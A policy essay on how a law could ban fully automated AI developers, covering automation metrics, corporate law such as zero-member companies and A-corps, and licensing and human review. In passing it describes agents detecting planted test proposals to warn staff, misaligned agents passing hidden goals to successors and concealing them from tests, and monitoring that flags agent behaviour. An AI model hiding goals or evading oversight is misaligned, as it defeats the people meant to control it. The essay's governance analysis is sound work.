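The cost of running agents is a better measure than their number. Warehouse robots need little computing power, so the warehouse firm falls far below the threshold. A company can't lower its bill by calling ten agents one agent, and a regulator can compare the company's figure with records from its data centres. Chan and colleagues think developers already track their compute closely and could fairly feasibly report how they divide it between uses. A statute should probably set the limit in operations rather than dollars, since prices change. For the example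 company, $58 million buys about 4×10^25 operations per employee each year, five times as many as its largest training run used in total.

The law would have to exclude computing power that serves customers. Otherwise it would cover a 20-person startup that has a huge computing bill because millions of people use its chatbot. Unless the law was limited to AI developers, it might also cover a small trading firm or a weather forecaster that uses agents heavily.

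But a company can lower any per-employee ratio by hiring more people, even if they do no work. The example company could get below $5 million per employee by hiring 128 people. At $100,000 each, they would cost $12.8 million a year, less than 1% of its research budget. Getting below 100 agents per employee would take 288 new people and about 2% of the budget. If the law counted only employees who supervise agents, the company would call every employee a supervisor. These ratios are therefore useful for deciding which companies to inspect, but not safe for deciding which to prohibit.

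### Who takes the reserved decisions?

A law could instead list the decisions that matter most and check who makes them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest some candidates: approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. They report that frontier developers haven't made clear which decisions they would always leave to humans. Anthropic, for instance, is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which.

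Stopping an agent probably shouldn't be on the list of decisions that require a human, although Pistillo and colleagues include shutdowns among their examples. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but nobody ended the run for another 2.5 hours. Requiring a human decision would have made an automatic shutdown illegal. It would be safer to let software stop an agent and require a human to restart it.

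The list of reserved decisions also has to be short. If the example company's 12 employees each work 2,000 hours a year, they have 24,000 hours between them. If they did nothing else, they could spend 120 hours on each of 200 reserved decisions a year, but less than half an hour on each of 50,000. A legislature that tried to keep people in charge by reserving as many decisions as possible would leave them approving decisions they had little time to examine.

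The obvious way to game this measure is to have a human sign whatever the agents propose. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which 86% of people's choices matched the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. If there were two equally attractive options, chance would have produced 50%, so the agents had a large influence even though people formally made every choice. A count of signatures would miss this influence. By that count, the example company scores 100%, the same as the conventional laboratory.

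Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones people reject. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto the screens of staff who check bags. If the example company's employees rejected 3 of 20 flawed proposals, the 95% confidence interval for their rejection rate would run from about 3% to 38%. If the laboratory's staff rejected 14 of 20, it would run from about 46% to 88%. These intervals don't overlap, so 20 flawed proposals would be enough to distinguish the company from the laboratory.

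Suitable bad proposals would be hard to write, however. An inattentive employee could spot flaws that were too obvious, and competent scientists would miss flaws that were too subtle. Experts also disagree about which research ideas are bad. People are more careful when they suspect a test, and the example company's agents could screen the proposals and warn the human employees. An outside inspector would therefore have to plant the proposals without the agents detecting them, and try them first on scientists who clearly make their own decisions.

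A company could also reserve only the minor decisions for people. Suppose people approve 990 of 1,000 experiments, while agents approve the ten largest, which use 90% of the computing power. People then make 99% of the decisions but control only 10% of the computing power. To detect this, the law could measure the share of research compute that agents commit without human approval. Pistillo and colleagues propose a related measure, the compute that agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion. A regulator could partly check such a figure against records from the machines, so it keeps some of the advantages of a compute threshold while also giving some indication of who controls the research.

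A rule based on reserved decisions would wrongly cover fewer companies than the other measures, as long as its list includes only decisions about AI development. The warehouse firm never approves a training run, so the rule wouldn't affect it. If the list also included ordinary business decisions such as ordering stock, the firm would break the law every few seconds.

### What would happen if everyone left?

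The last measure is the most intuitive. If all the employees walked out and the company carried on as usual, they probably weren't running it. An inspector could order a drill in which nobody came to work for 30 days and then compare the company's output with that of a normal month.

Running this test on an AI developer would be reckless, because it would create the unsupervised company that the ban is supposed to prevent. An inspector could instead run a shorter drill with the research computers switched off, look at what happened over a long holiday, or estimate the result from how often agents stop to wait for people. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of the time waiting for human input. At a laboratory where agents waited that much, most of the work would presumably stop soon after everyone left. Removing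 people could also let the company get much more done, since a session that never waited could do up to five times as much.

The test gives the wrong result for some very simple businesses. The warehouse firm continues at 85% because its repair crews work for a contractor and would still turn up. A company that owns a few patents and collects royalties by direct debit might run for years after its last employee left, though nobody would call it a superintelligence.

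It is also the easiest of the five to cheat. The example company could program its agents to shut down unless an employee pressed a button every morning. The company would then not survive two days without staff, even though the employee would decide nothing.

A broader version would measure whether AI research could continue without human labour anywhere in its supply chain, including chip factories. Chan and colleagues mention a measure of this kind, which they attribute to Trammell. It could help track AI's overall dependence on people. But it would barely distinguish the example company from other developers, because people still make its chips and maintain its power supply.

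### Automation is not superintelligence

These measures show who does a company's work or makes its decisions, not how capable its agents are, so they can't identify superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that carried out research with almost no human help but produced papers that deserved rejection. A company built from those agents would exceed most of the thresholds in the table.

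The opposite error is worse for a ban. A laboratory with 3,000 conscientious employees could train a superintelligent model without meeting any of the automation triggers, so a ban that used only those triggers would allow it.

The triggers can identify a condition that may come before superintelligence. The usual reason to worry about that condition is the speed of recursive self-improvement. Pistillo and colleagues give a reason that doesn't depend on speed. If the agents that train, test and approve a model have goals their developer didn't intend, they could pass those goals on to the next generation and hide them from the tests. If no human at the company makes real decisions, nobody would be in a position to notice. This is a reason to restrict automated AI developers even if they never come close to superintelligence, but it concerns loss of control, and a legislature that relies on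 it should say so in the law.

It also matters how often the condition leads to the danger, which nobody knows. Suppose there are 1,000 highly automated companies and one of them is on its way to superintelligence. A trigger that covers that company and only 2% of the others would be very accurate, but it would still cover about 20 harmless companies. That would be fine for deciding whom to inspect, which is what defenders of compute thresholds have in mind, but it is much harder to justify closing all 21 companies.

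Combining triggers would reduce mistakes. A ban might apply only to a company that spends heavily on compute for general-purpose AI research, has AI lead at least one line of that research from start to finish, and lets agents commit most of its research compute without a real human decision. The example company meets all three conditions, and would still meet them if it hired 128 idle people. The conventional laboratory meets the first and perhaps the second. The warehouse firm and the company with the patents meet none.

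This combination would still miss a small, efficient automated developer, and it would take effect late because most of the available metrics record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues add that automating the last task that only people can do, such as choosing the overall direction, might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. A ban triggered by a high average could therefore miss the most important step, so regulators would do better to watch for when agents start choosing the direction themselves.

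## Does corporate law require humans to be in charge?

A ban that depended on who makes a company's decisions could build on corporate law, which already reserves some positions for people, but the existing rules don't ensure that those people make the decisions. Delaware and the United Kingdom both require a company to have at least one human director, but a director who approves everything without reading it meets the requirement. American limited liability companies often don't need a human manager.

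### How software can use a company's legal powers

An AI agent can't own a computer or sign a contract in its own name. As Kolt notes, agents lack legal personhood, even though some of what they do would be a crime or a civil wrong if a human did it. A company has legal personhood (also called legal personality), so it can own property, make binding contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) defines legal personhood as the capacity to sue and be sued, and traces it back to the Roman Republic. Because a company has this capacity, people who deal with it don't have to track down everyone behind it. If the example company didn't pay a supplier, the supplier could sue the company without working out which of 30,000 agents placed the order.

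An ordinary corporation also remains the same legal person even if every part of it changes, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*. A bank that replaces all its clerks still owes its depositors the same money. Similarly, a company's legal status doesn't change when AI agents take over its work. Its contracts and debts continue, and it usually doesn't have to notify the office that registered it.

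AI agents therefore don't need legal personality of their own if they control a company that has it. Whether they can lawfully control one depends on which positions the law reserves for humans.

### Which positions need a human?

Founders and owners don't have to be human. One company can set up another and hold all its shares, and some chains of ownership never end in a person. For example, a foundation, which has no owners, controls most of the votes in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Corporate law doesn't require a company to have employees either.

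The main requirement is that directors be human. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most large American companies, requires at least one director, and every director must be a "natural person", meaning a human rather than another company. Cal Corporate Law's *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC* lists the same natural-person requirement in California and Nevada, and Nevada also sets a minimum age of 18.

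Delaware's corporate statute doesn't say that officers, who run a company from day to day, must be human. A corporation needs officers who can sign documents and stock certificates, but one person can hold every office, and failing to elect any officers doesn't dissolve the corporation. One human can therefore be a Delaware corporation's only director, officer and shareholder.

The example company's three directors could act as a board with very little effort. Two of them make a quorum under the default rule. The bylaws could lower the quorum to one, and that director's vote would then count as the board's decision. The directors could also act without meeting if all three consented to each action in writing or electronically. AI agents could draft every resolution and email it to the directors, who would only need to reply "I agree".

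Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The rule is written as if people write the reports. An AI agent's analysis might count as a company record, or a human officer might present it to the board, but a director who relied on it directly would have a less certain defence. This gives directors a reason to be careful, but it affects only their liability if something goes wrong and doesn't stop them from following the agents.

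The Delaware statute also has an exception that could matter more for automated companies. A corporation's founding certificate can transfer the board's powers to some other "person or persons", and Delaware's general definitions count a company as a person. A founder could try to give those powers to a second company that follows software. Humans would still have to fill the board seats, but they would have little to do. Justia's *2017 Delaware Code* (2017) includes a related option for close corporations, which have few shareholders. The shareholders can manage the business without a board if they accept the liabilities of directors. It isn't clear whether a court would let either arrangement put software in charge.

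The British rule is looser about the rest of the board. Until 2006 the UK had no limits on companies serving as directors of other companies, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2017). The *Companies Act 2006* now requires at least one human director, but any legal person can fill the other seats, according to its official explanatory note. A British version of the example company could therefore have one human director and two corporate ones, both run by agents. If the board decided by majority vote, the agents could outvote the human.

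Enforcement in the UK is also slow. If a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one and must give it between one and three months to comply. The offence is ignoring that order, so a company could operate for months without a human director before facing a fine. Parliament has passed a stricter rule that would void the appointment of any non-human director, apart from exceptions set by regulation, but by August 2026 it was in force only for limited purposes.

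Limited liability companies, or LLCs, are much more flexible. An LLC is an American type of company, popular with small businesses, whose owners (called members) set most of its rules in a private operating agreement. In Delaware, both members and managers can be companies, and state law directs courts to give maximum effect to the agreement. The state also requires very little information about who is in charge. As Arbel and colleagues note, the certificate that creates a Delaware LLC has to identify only a registered office and a registered agent, who receives legal papers for the company.

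Some lawyers would relax the rules for corporations as well. In a 2025 law journal note, Daeenabi argues that American corporations should be free to appoint AI directors alongside human and corporate ones. The Oxford Law Blogs article argues for a less radical change, which would let firms that specialize in board work serve as another company's whole board. Both arguments are about how to run a business well, so they wouldn't settle the matter for a legislature that wanted to prohibit fully automated companies.

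A few companies have already given software senior titles. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025) lists a Hong Kong investment firm that announced an AI board member called VITAL in 2014, a Chinese technology company with an AI chief executive called Tang Yu, and an Abu Dhabi holding company whose AI sits on the board as a non-voting observer. These titles are weak evidence of who makes a company's decisions, since humans may make them at a company that publicizes an AI chief executive, and AI may make them at one that lists human directors.

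### From the personless corporation to the zero-member company

In his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a "personless corporation". The company first buys back all of its own shares, so that it owns itself. It then replaces its workers and managers with computers and carries on business as before. Dan-Cohen used this thought experiment to argue that an organization's legal rights don't have to be the rights of the people inside it. He also suggested that an intelligent machine is a better metaphor for an organization than a person is.

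Delaware doesn't let a company vote its own shares, so if his corporation owned all of its shares, nobody could elect the human directors that the law requires.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, avoided this problem by using an LLC. Bayern (2016) is a reprint of an article in which, as Arbel and colleagues summarize it, he argues that the law of business entities already allows autonomous operation. His best-known method, the zero-member company, has four steps:

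1. A person files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The person transfers money and other property to the company, including whatever it needs to keep the software running.
4. The person withdraws, and nobody takes their place.

If all four steps work, the result is a company with no human member or manager that can own property, make contracts and go to court. The company, not the software, is the legal person, and its agreement treats the software's outputs as the company's decisions.

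In the second step, a company's agreement could refer to an AI system's output just as it could refer to a thermometer reading. An ice-cream company's agreement could require it to halve its prices whenever a thermometer shows less than 10°C, and nobody would think the thermometer had become a person. But an AI agent can settle questions that nobody foresaw, while the thermometer settles only one question, which people have thought about in advance.

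### Can the last person really leave?

Most legal objections concern the fourth step. One is that a member may have no right to withdraw. NY Business Divorce's *Does an LLC Member Have Absolute Power to Withdraw From the LLC* (2020) quotes lawyers who say the right varies by state. Tennessee lets an operating agreement remove both the right and the power to leave, and New York's statute restricts withdrawal. But this is a weak obstacle for Bayern's founder, who writes the agreement and can generally include a right to leave.

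A more serious objection is that an LLC needs members. Delaware's definition requires at least one, and a company that loses its last member must dissolve unless someone new joins within 90 days or another period set by its agreement. The uniform act that many states have adopted also has a 90-day rule. Bayern argues that some of these rules are defaults that an agreement can change, so a founder might set the period at 1,000 years.

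A judge would probably ask why the legislature allowed a delay at all. Rutledge (2021) discusses what happens when an LLC's only member dies, including "springing member" statutes, which bring in a replacement. Rules like these exist to save a business from an accident. They would be an odd basis for running a company without members forever, and a court could refuse to read them that way even if the wording seemed to allow it.

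An operating agreement is a contract, and once the only member has left, no human party remains to enforce or amend it. Delaware law partly addresses this by binding the company to the agreement. But if the software did not follow the agreement, the only party with a right to object would be the company, which the software controls.

A founder could try to get around the membership requirement by making two LLCs members of each other and then withdrawing from both. Each company would still have a member, as the statute requires, but neither would have a human one. A court might well treat this as a sham. There are also practical obstacles. For example, the Internal Revenue Service requires a private company that applies for a tax number to name an individual as its responsible party, and to report when that person changes.

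No court appears to have ruled on a zero-member company, so nobody can say with confidence whether it would survive.

The uncertainty matters less for a ban because the founder doesn't have to leave. If a member stays and does nothing, none of the objections to the fourth step apply, and the software still makes the decisions. The example company has 15 people who could fill this role, counting its employees and its board.

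### LoPucki's warning about lax charters

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, thought the law was already dangerously permissive. LoPucki (2018) wrote in *Algorithmic entities*, a newspaper column, that legal scholars agree anyone can lawfully put an algorithm in control of a corporation. This claim goes further than Bayern's LLC, and it is consistent with the rules on human directors only if a director may lawfully always follow the algorithm's recommendations.

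LoPucki's law review article *Algorithmic Entities* argues that governments would struggle to stop algorithms from controlling companies. American states don't know who controls the companies they charter, so they can't tell which ones have non-human controllers. States also compete for charters, because they earn fees from every company that registers. Courts in other states generally apply the chartering state's law to a company's internal affairs, even if the company does all its business elsewhere. If even one state didn't require human control, founders could register new companies there, and existing companies could move their registration there.

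Congress passed a law requiring many companies to report their real owners, but Arbel and colleagues note that companies created in the United States are now exempt. Even a complete list of owners wouldn't show whether the owners or their software made the company's decisions.

The evidence on competition between states is more mixed than LoPucki's argument suggests. Delaware and Nevada compete for corporations, yet both still require human directors. The effect of competition is clearer in LLC law, since a founder can avoid that requirement by forming an LLC instead of a corporation.

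His argument is also mainly about charters, and a ban wouldn't have to work through them. Congress could prohibit certain AI research by any company operating in the United States, wherever it was registered. The research would then be illegal even under a lax charter, though the charter would still affect how easily investigators could find the people responsible.

### Companies that states let software manage

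Wyoming in 2021 and Tennessee in 2022 passed laws for decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. Members of a DAO typically pool money and vote on how to use it, and programs called smart contracts carry out the results automatically. Wyoming treats a qualifying DAO as a kind of LLC. Its original law let a DAO choose to be managed by its members or by an algorithm. If a DAO was managed by an algorithm, it had to have smart contracts that someone could update. Tennessee also allows management by smart contract.

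The step from these laws to companies run by AI seems larger than Arbel and colleagues suggest. They see it as a modest conceptual step because both let secure software replace human managers. But a smart contract that counts votes and pays out money only does a treasurer's job, and the members still choose what the company does, whereas an AI manager would make those choices too. The two statutes show that a legislature will accept a company without human managers, but they were a response to online investment clubs and are little evidence that lawmakers would accept a company that sets its own goals.

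### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Other legislation goes in the opposite direction. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. Ohio's HB 469, introduced in 2025, would do the same. It would also bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, as would Missouri's SB 1474.

A law that only denies personhood to AI would not affect Bayern's company, because the legal person is the company, not the software. Laws that bar AI from holding company positions are more restrictive, but a company can comply by giving the titles to humans.

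These bills are still useful for their main purpose, which is to stop people from blaming their software. If an AI system can't be a legal person, a developer can't argue that the system alone is responsible for the harm it caused. A ban would need the same principle, along with a way to identify which humans to hold responsible.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues introduce their proposal with an invented case in which someone asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which agent made the decision.

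The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a new kind of company that identifiable humans own and AI runs. It would work like this:

1. A human registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, which lets it act for the company.
3. The manager issues more limited permissions to other agents. One might be able to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
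4. Anyone dealing with an agent checks its permission against a public registry.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the permissions back to the manager's key, the company and its owners.

The company couldn't excuse itself by arguing that an agent had exceeded its authority, because any act under its key would count as the company's own. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could hold them personally liable in some cases, such as fraud.

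Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough companies to join the registry voluntarily, since a money launderer and a dishonest customer might both prefer anonymity. They would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check the agents they deal with. Hadfield proposes a similar registry and points out that if businesses could deal only with registered agents, a government could cut an agent off from the market by revoking its registration.

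Revocation would stop the example company's sales agents much sooner than its research agents, as would the internet cut-off in the US ban bill. Revocation would affect the research agents only indirectly, for example if the company's cloud provider had to check registration before renting out more computers.

The A-corp is a problematic model for a ban because it would legalize the arrangement the ban is meant to prevent. Humans would only have to own the company, which is the last of the four degrees of automation.

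Arbel and colleagues also predict that A-corps will come to behave like single agents with coherent goals. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it has a strong reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Companies whose managers choose badly will waste their resources and go out of business, leaving the more coherent ones. Arbel and colleagues consider this coherence an advantage, because a company that wants to keep its property will respond to fines and lawsuits.

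The same prediction could be read as a warning. If it is right, competition would turn loosely connected groups of agents into unified ones, which are most likely to count as a single AI system under the US ban bill. Arbel and colleagues reply to such worries that courts could confiscate a dangerous A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping it. Both replies depend on no A-corp becoming much more capable than the courts and its competitors combined. That assumption may be reasonable for an automated shop, but people support a superintelligence ban because they fear that the assumption will eventually fail.

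### What a ban could borrow

The table applies the main rules to the example company, assuming that its agents continue to make all the important decisions.

| Rule | What it would establish | How the company could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Every director is human (Delaware) | Three people hold the office | They approve what the agents draft |
| At least one director is human (UK) | One person holds the office | Corporate directors outvote that person |
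| AI can't hold a company position (Ohio and Missouri bills) | No software has a title | It gives the titles to its employees |
| Humans own the company and register it (A-corp) | Who the owners are, and which key authorized an act | The owners give the key to an AI manager |

A company can meet a requirement to have human directors and still leave its decisions to AI agents. The requirement would still be worth including in a ban, because it gives investigators someone to question and courts someone to punish, and the threat of punishment gives that person a reason to check what the agents are doing. The UK has also begun requiring directors to verify their identities, which makes it harder to register a fictitious director. But all of this would apply equally to a director who understood nothing about the company's research.

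Another concept in British law, the "shadow director", comes closer to the real question. A shadow director is a person whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to following, whatever that person's title. Software can't be a shadow director because it isn't a person, but a legislature could adapt the test to ask whether the directors are accustomed to following their AI agents. A record of approving all of the agents' last 400 proposals, often within a minute, would be good evidence that they were.

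The test would need an exception for ordinary advice, like the British test's exception for professional advisers. A board that usually accepts its engineers' recommendations hasn't given up control, and the same could be true of one that usually accepts good recommendations from AI. Regulators would have to find out whether the directors could recognize a bad recommendation.

The most useful part of the A-corp is its record of permissions. A ban could require a human to hold the key for a few reserved decisions, such as starting a large training run, and forbid that person from passing it to an agent. Each use of the key would leave a record of who approved what and when. This would be better evidence of human control than a list of directors, although someone would still have to check that the person holding the key understood the decision.

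## Could licensing and supervision enforce the prohibition?

A rule that a human must approve large training runs does little unless someone outside the company can check how that person decides. Banks and nuclear plants face such checks because they need a licence to operate, and a similar licence could enforce a ban on fully automated AI companies. It would shift the burden of proof from the government to the company, which would have to show that people are in charge. But most of a supervisor's usual tools depend on the firm having enough people who understand what it does, and the example company has 12.

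### A crime without a licence

In the UK, running a business that accepts deposits without authorisation is a crime under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the business was badly run or that anyone lost money. A company that wants to be a bank has to meet a list of conditions, and has to show, among other things, that the regulators can supervise it effectively given how it organises its business.

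Regulators also refuse to license some kinds of bank. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, tells countries not to approve shell banks. A shell bank has no physical presence in the country that licenses it and doesn't belong to a properly supervised financial group. Under the Task Force's definition, physical presence means "meaningful mind and management" in the country, and a local agent or a few low-level staff don't count. This may be the closest existing rule to a ban on fully automated AI companies, since it prohibits a type of company for having nobody with real authority in the country.

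Nuclear law combines a licence with a ban in the same way. The US Atomic Energy Act makes it illegal to operate a reactor without a licence. Private companies can get a licence to run a power station, but not to make nuclear weapons for themselves.

A superintelligence ban could require a licence for AI research above a certain size and forbid the regulator from licensing any company whose agents make the reserved decisions. The example company would commit a crime if it continued its research without a licence, and it couldn't get one until people made those decisions. The government would only have to prove how much AI research the company did, mostly from invoices. If nobody could tell whether the 12 employees really controlled the research, the company wouldn't get a licence, whereas under a simple ban the government would lose its case.

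If the law required a licence from any company that met the spending trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan, the regulator would have only a handful of companies to examine. However, a small, efficient developer would not need a licence.

A supporter of the ban could object that licensing would replace the prohibition with a permission that lobbying could make easier to get. The legislature could reduce this risk by writing the exclusion of fully automated companies into the statute, so that the regulator couldn't waive it. But the regulator would still have to judge whether people really made the decisions, and a regulator friendly to the companies could judge this leniently.

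### Managers who answer for the company

In Britain, a bank's most senior managers need approval from regulators, who first assess their honesty, competence and financial soundness. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has also required a written statement of each of these managers' responsibilities. When a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can penalize the manager responsible for that area if he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

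In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use them. Five years later, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly managed the supplier responsible for the move. A head of research who started a dangerous training run because the AI agents said it was safe would be in a similar position.

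The fitness test works less well for AI companies, because it assumes that the managers are people. A banker's record is informative because the same person will still be doing the job next year. A new version of a model has no record of its own, and an AI company might replace its managing agents every few months. The regulator could test each version, but that would bring back the problems of testing models.

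It is also unclear what "reasonable steps" would mean for someone responsible for 2,500 agents. If nothing that person could have done would have made a difference, a tribunal might decide that they had done nothing wrong. To prevent this, the law could make it an offence to accept responsibility for an operation that one person can't supervise. A careful candidate would then refuse the job, and the company would have nobody to name on its licence application.

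### How many people does a control room need?

US rules generally require a nuclear plant with one operating reactor to staff its control room with at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift, and one of them must be at the controls at all times. This works because engineers design reactors so that a small crew can keep up with whatever goes wrong. When the reactor company NuScale wanted three operators to run as many as 12 small reactors from one room, it tested crews on a simulator, and the US regulator eventually accepted the plan.

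A fixed minimum makes less sense for an AI company, because the number of decisions can grow tenfold as soon as the company rents more computers. But a regulator could still use a simulator, staging an emergency on a copy of the company's systems to see whether the people on duty noticed it, understood it and stopped the right agents. If they failed, the company would have to hire more people or run fewer agents.

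British nuclear site licences also require the operator to keep enough staff to run the site safely and to control any reorganization that could affect safety. Under the same condition, an AI developer would have to assess the change before replacing 600 researchers with agents, and the regulator could object before the researchers left. This would help with companies that automate gradually. A company that started with 12 people would have no large staff to replace, so the regulator would also need to set a minimum staffing level when it granted the licence.

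Financial regulators also make large firms plan for their own closure. These wind-down plans usually assume that key employees will stay for a few months to finish contracts and return customers' money. At the example company, agents do that work, and the regulator might have ordered the closure because it didn't trust those agents. The plan would have to name an outside administrator who could keep the records, handle the customers and take control of the computers without the agents' help. The company would also have to set money aside in advance, as nuclear operators do for dismantling their plants, because a company whose investors pay for half of its research may have nothing left once they stop.

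### Six seconds per decision

The simplest way to keep people in charge would be to make them approve every important decision, but they could have only seconds for each one. Suppose the example company's agents make 60,000 consequential decisions a day, or two per agent. If its 12 employees divided these among themselves and worked eight hours without a break, each decision would get 5.76 seconds.

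Reviewing each decision for one minute would take 125 people, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take 1,250. Supporters of a ban might welcome that, since a company with 1,250 human reviewers is no longer fully automated. But the company would need another 1,250 if it doubled its agents, so it would have a strong reason to shorten the reviews.

The 12 employees could check a random sample instead. At ten minutes per decision, they could examine 576 decisions a day, or about 1%. Suppose that 60 decisions a day are harmful and that the employees recognize 70% of those they see. They would then have an 87% chance of finding at least one within five days, but the agents would have carried out about 300 harmful decisions by then. A supervisor can use a sample to learn that something is wrong with the company, but sampling can't replace approving each decision in advance.

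Developers mostly use software to choose which activity people review. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring software escalates likely violations of critical security boundaries to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At 30 minutes per alert, the example company's employees could review 192 a day, so software would have to clear the other 99.7% of the decisions.

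Like OpenAI's rule, a law should require work to stop when reviewers run out of time. Someone with six seconds per decision will probably approve whatever is on the screen, because refusing requires an explanation. If work stopped by default, a company that overwhelmed its reviewers would slow itself down. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

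### Do human approvers catch errors?

People check a machine's work less carefully when the machine is usually right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid. When the aid didn't point out an event, the people using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had no aid and faced the same events.

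Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists got 82% right when the suggested rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. The example company's employees would have a harder task, because the radiologists could at least look at the same image as the AI and judge it with their own training.

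Rare errors are also easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in images that resembled airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If 1% of the example company's 60,000 daily decisions were bad and its employees also missed 30% of those, they would approve 180 bad decisions a day, even with unlimited time. This is another reason to plant flawed proposals among the real ones, since people who see flaws more often might look harder for them.

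These experiments involved reading instruments and images, which differs from approving a research plan. Even in the worst case, people caught some of the errors, so the experiments don't show that approval is useless. In a follow-up study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. That supports something like the Senior Managers Regime, as long as managers have enough time to do the work they are responsible for.

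### Which decisions could people really make?

A decision is worth reserving for people if it is rare, has large consequences and leaves a record that an outsider can check. Starting a training run, changing the agents' goals, expanding computing power and restarting agents after an emergency stop are good candidates. The yearly numbers below are assumptions about the example company.

| Reserved decision | Times a year | What an outsider could check |
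|---|---|---|
| Start a training run above a set size | 20 | Chip and power use |
| Change the agents' standing goals or permissions | 40 | The text a human signed against the text in use |
| Buy or rent more computing power | 30 | Contracts and invoices |
| Restart agents after an emergency stop | 10 | Logs kept outside the company |

If three employees each spent 40 hours on each of these 100 decisions, the work would take 12,000 hours a year, half the working time of all 12 employees. That is demanding but possible. Unlike six seconds, 40 hours is enough time to run tests and ask someone outside the company for advice.

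The delay would also be tolerable for large training runs. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, 5,000 H100s would take about 46 days to complete the example company's largest run. A week of review would add 15% to that, or no time at all if people reviewed the plan while the agents prepared the run. The law would need to count related small runs together, since otherwise most of the research could be done in runs below the set size.

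Controls on computing power are the easiest of these to enforce, because another company sells it. A cloud provider could refuse a large order unless a named person had signed it. However, an AI company could move chips it already uses from customer service to research without a new contract, so large transfers between the two would have to count as an expansion.

Changes of goals are the hardest decisions to reserve for people. A managing agent sets a goal whenever it gives another agent a task, so reserving every change would again require the 60,000 approvals. People could realistically approve only the standing instructions for all the agents, the limits on what they may do, and the rules for scoring them in training. But a new model might interpret the same instructions differently, so replacing the managing model should probably count as a change of goals.

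Software could then enforce the approved limits on ordinary decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI system under an identified legal person and attaching machine-readable legal terms, which software would check whenever the system acted. People would make their judgements when they wrote the terms. This avoids the six-second problem for cases that people foresee, but in research many of the important cases are unforeseen.

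### A safety case before each training run

Approval also depends on what the approver gets to read. In some dangerous industries, the operator has to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a nuclear plant, it would cover what could fail, what would happen next and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The regulator's specialists then look for flaws in it.

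In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts). Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because AI systems behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability.

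Some of the guidelines described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* resemble the reserved decisions and named responsibilities above. Under these guidelines, several senior leaders should review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run. The executives in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

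Several vetoes are better than one only if the people holding them make different mistakes. Suppose each of three executives overlooks a serious flaw 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three overlook it only 2.7% of the time. But if they all rely on the same summary, written by the same agents, all three could overlook it close to 30% of the time. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that they aren't concentrated at one level of management, but the example company has very few technical staff.

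The example company also has few people who could write a safety case. Engineers who know the reactor write the one for a nuclear plant, but here agents would write it, and the system they were assessing might be their own successor. The 12 employees could question parts of the argument, but a regulator would probably have to repeat the main tests with its own staff and computers, because the documents would mostly contain the agents' opinions.

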